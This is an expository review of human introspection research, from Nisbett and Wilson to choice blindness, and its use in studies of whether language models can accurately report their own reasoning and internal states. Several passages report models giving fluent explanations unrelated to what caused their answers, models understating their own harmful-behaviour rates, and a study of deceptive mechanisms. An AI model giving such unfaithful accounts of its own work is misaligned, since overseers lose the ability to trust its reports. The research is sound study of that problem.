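Ericsson and Simon found only one study that claimed to show a conflict between what people said during a task and what they did. In it, Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct placements, people placed 71.8% of the cards correctly but stated a correct or nearly equivalent rule on only 48.4% of trials, so they seemed to be following a rule they could not state.

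Dulany and O'Connell showed in 1963 that guessing could explain the gap. A person who does not know the rule still has a 50% chance of choosing the right pile. Suppose people knew the right pile on a share *k* of the trials and guessed on the rest:

k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = 0.718, so k = 0.436

People therefore knew the right pile on about 43.6% of trials, close to the 48.4% on which they stated a correct rule. Dulany and O'Connell also found that people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

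This shows that people can reliably say what they are about to do when they are deliberately following a rule, but not that they generally know what causes their choices. The stocking shoppers also chose the pair they called best, but did not know why it had seemed best.

### The two cords

Both sides also discussed a problem-solving experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords swaying, and they typically found this solution within a minute. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the swaying cord had helped.

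Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these people had observed the hint's effect. Maier had shown some people a decoy, a weight twirled on a cord, before they saw the swaying cord. The decoy did not help people solve the problem, but all those who saw it first said that it had helped and that the swaying cord had not. Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that people were naming a plausible cause, whether or not it was the real one.

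Ericsson and Simon emphasised instead that the people who said the solution had come to them in a single step did not remember the real hint, while everyone who described more than one step did. They suggested that the swaying cord may sometimes have led so directly to the solution that it was barely in short-term memory, if at all. People who got there in several steps would have attended to the cord for longer, so they could report it.

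Ericsson and Simon did not discuss the decoy, but their model can accommodate it. People may have remembered the twirling weight correctly and been wrong only in thinking that it had helped. The result Ericsson and Simon emphasised could also have another explanation. Someone who happened to remember the swaying cord might have added it to their story afterwards, giving it an extra step. Maier questioned people only after they had finished, so we cannot tell from the study which explanation is right. A think-aloud protocol might have shown whether people were thinking about the cord before they found the solution.

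### Testing think-aloud protocols

In *The validity of verbal protocols* (1989), Russo, Johnson and Stephens tested whether thinking aloud is as harmless as Ericsson and Simon had claimed. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem and compared their accuracy when thinking aloud and when working in silence. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three three-digit numbers, and raised it by 20 points when they picked the better of two gambles. It had no significant effect on accuracy with anagrams or with Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns.

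Ericsson and Simon's theory could account for the trouble with addition, because addition puts a heavy load on short-term memory. But the theory implied that thinking aloud should not affect choices between gambles, where the numbers are easy to put into words, and that it was more likely to affect work on the visual patterns. Russo and colleagues suggested that students may have worked harder on the gambles because someone was listening. Each of these accuracy figures comes from only six students, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

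In other conditions, the students solved each problem silently and then immediately reported what they had been thinking. When they had only their answer in front of them, they averaged 4.6 statements for each visual pattern, compared with 17.7 for students who had thought aloud. But when they could see the original addition problem again, they averaged 13.3 statements, compared with 10.1 for those who had thought aloud. Russo and colleagues concluded that students had been fabricating, working out plausible steps from the problem and reporting them as memories.

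That may be right, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody had a perfect record of what the students thought, so Russo and colleagues used the think-aloud protocols as the standard. Addition was the task at which thinking aloud had made students worse, and those who thought aloud may have left some steps out.

Russo and colleagues recommended that researchers test whether thinking aloud affects a task by including a group that works in silence, rather than relying on theory. Such a test can show whether talking changes how well people do, but not whether they report their thoughts truthfully. Russo and colleagues still considered think-aloud protocols uniquely useful for understanding how people think.

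### Choice blindness

Ericsson and Simon advised against asking people for reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues did ask for reasons, but sometimes for a choice the person had not made.

An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained the choice. On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph and used a conjuring trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

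Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, three of them with a swap. Two participants saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed only 46 of these (13%) at the time. Afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly specific questions and finally revealed the trick. Anyone who then said they had noticed something could pick out the faces they thought were swapped. Even when the experimenters counted these later identifications generously, participants had detected at most 26% of the swaps.

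Participants were no better at noticing swaps between less similar faces. They did somewhat better with unlimited time to choose, but even then they immediately noticed no more than 27% of swaps between the less similar faces. Johansson and colleagues named the effect *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that the option shown is not the one chosen. Of the participants who noticed none of the swaps, 84% said they would have noticed a swap if the experiment had included one.

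Some participants gave reasons that fitted only the wrong face, such as praising blonde hair after choosing a dark-haired woman. These reasons could not have motivated the original choice, so they are clear cases of confabulation. Other reasons fitted only the face they had really chosen: someone holding a picture of a solemn woman might say they chose her because she smiled. Others, such as a remark about a nice nose, could have applied to either face. Independent raters who did not know which choices were real found the explanations of real and swapped choices equally confident, detailed and emotional.

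In 2006 Johansson and colleagues looked for subtler differences in a new set of explanations. They tested 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. They then analysed 228 explanations of ordinary choices and 163 of swapped ones. About half the explanations were short, averaging 20 words. For the rest, which averaged 97 words, the experimenter encouraged people to keep talking for up to a minute. The researchers expected large differences. They counted hedges, pauses, laughter, pronouns and many other features, including some that other researchers had used to detect lies. They also used a computer to compare the meanings of the texts, based on which words tend to occur together.

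The researchers found two significant differences, both in the long explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words when people explained real choices and 7.8% when they explained swapped ones. Positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%, respectively. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With more than 30 measures, one or two such results would be expected by chance. The same kinds of analysis revealed more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so the measures were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

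### What can swapped choices show?

These experiments show that people can give fluent, sincere reasons for a choice they never made, but they do not show that people invent their reasons for real choices. Someone holding a photograph they believe they chose can easily say what is attractive about it. If they did choose it, the features they mention may well be the ones that attracted them. To find out, researchers would have to measure what influenced the choice, as Morris and colleagues did with homes and films, and compare the result with the reasons people give.

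Looking at the photograph may also encourage people to reconstruct their reasons. Russo and colleagues suspected that seeing an addition problem again led students to report steps they had never taken. Someone explaining a swapped choice also has a picture in front of them, but it shows the face they didn't choose.

In a commentary published with the 2006 analysis by Johansson and colleagues, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard argued that people may confabulate only in unusual circumstances. Participants probably did not care much which face was more attractive, so when the wrong face turned up, finding new reasons for their action was easier than accepting that it had somehow failed. Some might also have suspected a swap without wanting to say so. Moore and Haggard suggested testing moral decisions, which matter more to people. They also argued that people are usually right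 that they are acting, even if they invent some of their reasons.

Johansson and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people may sometimes confabulate about some kinds of decision. They doubted that participants were hiding their suspicions, because many were astonished to learn about the swaps, and most of those who had missed a swap were sure they would have noticed one.

They also described a supermarket experiment in which shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose a favourite. The experimenters then secretly switched the contents of the containers and asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the options were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they detected fewer than half. Choosing jam is an ordinary decision but not an important one, so the experiment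 only partly answers the objection.

Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, cite later findings of choice blindness in financial, political and moral decisions. They also repeated the face experiment on a computer with 80 people. Participants moved a cursor to the face they preferred while images of playing cards covered both faces. When the computer swapped the faces, participants accepted the wrong one 77% of the time, although they could click a button to say that they preferred the other, which should have made it less awkward to object. Hall and Johansson took part in both studies, so this was not an independent replication, though Moore, the earlier critic, was also an author. It also provides less evidence about confabulation than the original, because participants picked their main reason from a list.

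In another condition, the computer forced the cursor towards the wrong card but then revealed the face that the participant had wanted. Participants rejected that face 59% of the time, and were very confident when they did. Vogel and colleagues think that people may judge which face they chose partly by whether the movement felt right. These participants were often wrong about which of two faces they had preferred only seconds earlier, although Nisbett and Wilson had assumed that people know their own evaluations better than observers do.

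## How AI researchers use the 1977 paper

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer what people write. When asked why it gave an answer, it usually offers a fluent reason, but that reason may have nothing to do with what caused the answer. Researchers therefore face the same problem as Nisbett and Wilson. Some cite the 1977 paper as a warning about explanations that merely sound right. Others run observer comparisons on models, with or without citing the paper.

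### Explanations that leave out the cause

Miles Turpin and three colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed models several example multiple-choice questions, with the answers reordered so that the right one was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on a new question, but their written reasons did not mention the pattern. The stocking shoppers similarly gave plausible reasons for a choice that position had influenced.

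In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models added two-digit numbers. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying. People add this way, and the model could have learned the description from text. Its explanation resembles an a priori causal theory that doesn't fit the case.

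Šekrst and Geld (2026) cite the 1977 paper in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They discuss an Anthropic tool that produces English descriptions of a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. One copy of the model writes a short description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

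Šekrst and Geld object that a description can succeed by identifying an activation without correctly explaining what it does. Suppose an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" in order to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the part about the words, so the stated purpose could be false without affecting the score. To check the purpose, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts. Anthropic's researchers did this with a rhyming couplet. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of the planned rhyme and shifted the activation to match, and the model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

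Šekrst and Geld cite Nisbett and Wilson for the point that people can explain a judgement coherently without having access to the process behind it. They add Ericsson and Simon's qualification that people can still report information they attended to during a task, but warn that this framework does not carry over directly, because the tool interprets an activation after the computation. They also mention Smith and Miller's objection that group differences cannot show what any one person could observe. They think this objection matters less here, since they need only the weaker claim that a coherent report may be inaccurate. This is a careful use of the paper, because the weaker claim has held up much better against criticism than the claim that people have no access to their mental processes.

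Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, cite Nisbett and Wilson among several authors who doubt that people have privileged access to their own minds. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini's account included jotting down words, picturing the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini could not have read the poem aloud, and they concluded that it was most likely imitating the way people describe their writing.

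### Do models know themselves better than other models do?

Comșa and Shanahan took a second example more seriously. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Gemini had no direct access to the setting, but it could sometimes infer the temperature by writing a sentence and judging the result. After writing "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", it correctly answered that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer.

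Siyuan Song and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that a model with privileged access should judge its own state better than another model that sees the same prompt and output. This is very close to the criterion for awareness that Nisbett and Wilson proposed in 1977.

Models passed a test of this kind in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). The researchers replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was consistently more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. Part of this advantage may come from the reasoning that some models write before they answer, which the other model does not see. But the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which write no such reasoning.

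The test may have been too easy, because the rival explanations always came from a different family of models. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar dispute. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and these models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Critics replied that a model is better at predicting models that resemble it, and it resembles itself most. Lindsey accepts that models are better at predicting themselves, but doubts that these results show any awareness of their own processing. Morris and colleagues had looked for a similar effect among people and found none.

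Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models had almost no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They ran twelve models through nine tests of behaviour, such as lying under pressure or abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. For each test, they measured how often a model behaved that way under different conditions and asked it to predict those rates. When a model was given only a description of the situation, its predictions barely correlated with its behaviour (.04). When it was given the exact test questions, the correlation rose to .24. But its behaviour correlated just as well with its answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" (.28), and better with other models' answers about themselves (.35).

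The .35 is partly due to averaging, which cancels out some of the individual models' errors. It is fairer to compare how well each model's answers fitted its own behaviour with how well they fitted other models' behaviour, and that difference was only .02. On some tests there was also little private knowledge to have, since the models largely agreed on which exam subjects were hard. They differed far more on two tests of whether they followed policies during longer tasks. Even there, a model's own answers correlated .11 and .22 with its behaviour, compared with .24 and .21 for other models' answers. Blandfort and Pawar note that on these tests a model saw only the opening situation, so it may have been unable to forecast a long interaction.

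The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was to lower its predicted rates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points, compared with asking about AI agents in general. Otherwise the pattern resembles the job-applicant experiment, in which readers and observers apparently relied on the same beliefs.

Training has not reliably given models an advantage in predicting themselves either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on examples of their own behaviour and of each other's. Each learned to predict the other as accurately as the other predicted itself.

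### Altering what a model should report

AI researchers can read and change a model's activations. This lets them come closer than psychologists can to inserting a chosen thought and then asking about it, so they know what a correct report would be. Psychologists can swap a photograph, but they cannot put a thought directly into someone's mind.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computation of eight fairly small models as they worked on ordinary test questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. Ferrara included sham runs with no change so that a model could not do well by always answering yes. Other runs disturbed the computation at random, to test whether models detected the particular change or just general damage. An unaltered copy of the model also answered from the visible text alone, to check whether the text revealed the change.

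None of the models reliably distinguished altered runs from sham runs. Most of the evidence comes from 11,216 pairs of runs on two of them. Ferrara calculated how often a model's report ranked the altered run above the sham one, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 50%, and the reports scored about 50.07%. The comparison of all eight models had only 508 pairs, so it could more easily have missed a small ability in the other six.

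The two models failed in opposite ways. Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed. Mistral-7B reported a change in 94.9% of the altered runs for which it gave a usable answer, but it also reported one in 89.5% of the sham runs.

Yet a simple statistical classifier could use the activations to distinguish altered runs from sham runs, with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. Ferrara also trained a version of Qwen to report one type of change. It then answered correctly on all 100 sham runs and all 100 altered runs, which used changes it had not seen in training. This suggests a true error rate below about 3%, so the test can detect accurate reports when a model makes them. The ordinary Qwen always answered no, but its confidence weakly reflected the change, averaging .86 in sham runs and .62 in altered ones.

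Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had more success in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They marked ten positions in a text and, without changing the text, added a pattern representing a concept to the model's activations at one of them. On average, three models named the right position between 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers added nothing, the models correctly answered "none" between 63% and 89% of the time.

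One of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, had done no better than chance in Ferrara's study, although on only 56 pairs. The kind of change may explain the difference. Zou and colleagues selected the concepts, strength and model layer that had worked best in earlier trials, while many of Ferrara's changes scaled or erased part of the computation and had no particular meaning. Neither study measures how well a model can report what happens in its activations when nobody has interfered with them.

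Zou and colleagues also identified small groups of components that the reports depended on. One group influenced whether a model reported any change, and another helped select which position it reported. When the researchers redirected the second group to a different position, the models most often reported that position instead. Psychologists have no comparable way to trace how a person arrives at a verbal report.

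### The 1977 paper as a control text

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model read a summary of Nisbett and Wilson's paper. They added a concept, such as cats or death, to the model's activations during the first part of a conversation, then stopped adding it and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. With no further information, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. After it read a text explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

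To test whether any text about introspection would have this effect, the researchers wrote one of similar length about introspection in human psychology, covering the 1977 paper, choice blindness, and Ericsson and Simon's work. They used Nisbett and Wilson's paper only as material for the experiment and did not include it in their reference list. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 70% with the text about models, but at most 57% with the psychology text or any of the other control texts, so the topic of introspection alone did not explain the improvement.

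The result depends heavily on the model and the question. In a larger Llama model, the text about AI introspection reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, mostly because the model began to answer yes when nothing had been injected. When the researchers asked the Qwen model in poetic language whether anything was "echoing", it was best at identifying *which* concept they had injected if it had been given the psychology text. They suggest that texts about manipulating a model's internals may trigger a trained habit of denying inner states, and that a text about people would not, but they have not tested this.

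### Do decisions and reports share a cause?

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report how much weight they give each attribute when choosing, much as Morris and colleagues had done with people choosing homes and films. They trained models to choose on behalf of fictional characters with randomly generated preferences. The models learned these preferences only from examples of choices. Because the weights were random, common sense about hotels or washing machines would not help the models report them correctly.

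Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated this with the Qwen3 family of models and 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. They estimated the weights a model used from its choices, then asked it for the weights in a separate conversation, where it could not see those choices. An early version of the largest model already chose well, with a correlation of .82 between the weights it used and the intended ones. But its reported weights correlated only about .25 with those it used. After more training on choices, with none on reporting weights, the first correlation rose to .92 and the second to .83.

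An accurate report might still not come from the process it describes. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose about equally well, but only one reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each component of a model contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured the similarity between the two patterns, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity was .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and had the model do the other. Inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many components as accurate ones to recover the same share of their normal behaviour.

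Atkinson and colleagues do not cite Nisbett and Wilson, but they offer a way to investigate the pair's boldest claim, that even correct reports do not come from introspection. They suggest that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which is how Nisbett and Wilson saw people whose theories happened to fit. The method cannot yet identify one, because the two groups' similarity scores overlap. All the accurate reporters were also built on the version with more training, which may account for some of the difference in similarity.

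### How far the comparison goes

Nisbett and Wilson thought people took many of their causal theories from their culture. Language models learn from an enormous record of that culture, including explanations of why people chose a job or how they wrote a poem. A model can easily produce a plausible explanation of its own output whether or not it has any access to the cause, so a plausible explanation is poor evidence that it has such access.

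Experiments on people do not settle what a model can report. Ferrara's Qwen model went from chance to near-perfect reports after training on 800 examples, while the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings had no comparable training. Models may also fail for reasons that do not apply to people. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers asked models about a secret choice. When the researchers had placed a choice in the conversation beforehand, two models recovered it in all 160 cases. When they had not, the models had no earlier choice to retrieve, and their explanations followed whatever choice they then named. By contrast, people who explained a swapped photograph had made a real choice a few seconds earlier.

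Models and people can also differ in what record they have of a choice. In a choice-blindness test from *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), the researchers told models that they had preferred the response they had actually rejected, but left the original answer in the conversation. A model could discover the error by rereading, whereas a person handed the wrong photograph in the human version of the test has to remember which one they chose.

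Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which resembles a think-aloud protocol because it happens during the task. Ericsson and Simon, however, assumed that people voice thoughts they already have. A model's written steps become part of the text from which it produces its answer, so writing them can help produce that answer. The answer may also not depend on them. Šekrst and Geld describe experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or added errors to it, and the answer often stayed the same. The UK AI Security Institute has also found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Think-aloud protocols similarly miss how a person recognises a face or uses a well-practised skill, but those tasks are usually easy for the person.

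Asking for a report can also change the state a researcher wants to measure, as Ericsson and Simon warned about asking people for reasons. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight models to rate states such as happiness and interest from 0 to 9 during conversations, and measured the same states from the models' activations. Where the ratings and measurements agreed at all, measurements taken before the question explained on average 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and those taken after it explained 13.6%. A question about the length of the model's last reply shifted the measured states just as much as a question about happiness, so the shift did not depend on asking the model to examine itself. A rating may still give researchers some information about the model's state as it answers, but very little about its state before the question.
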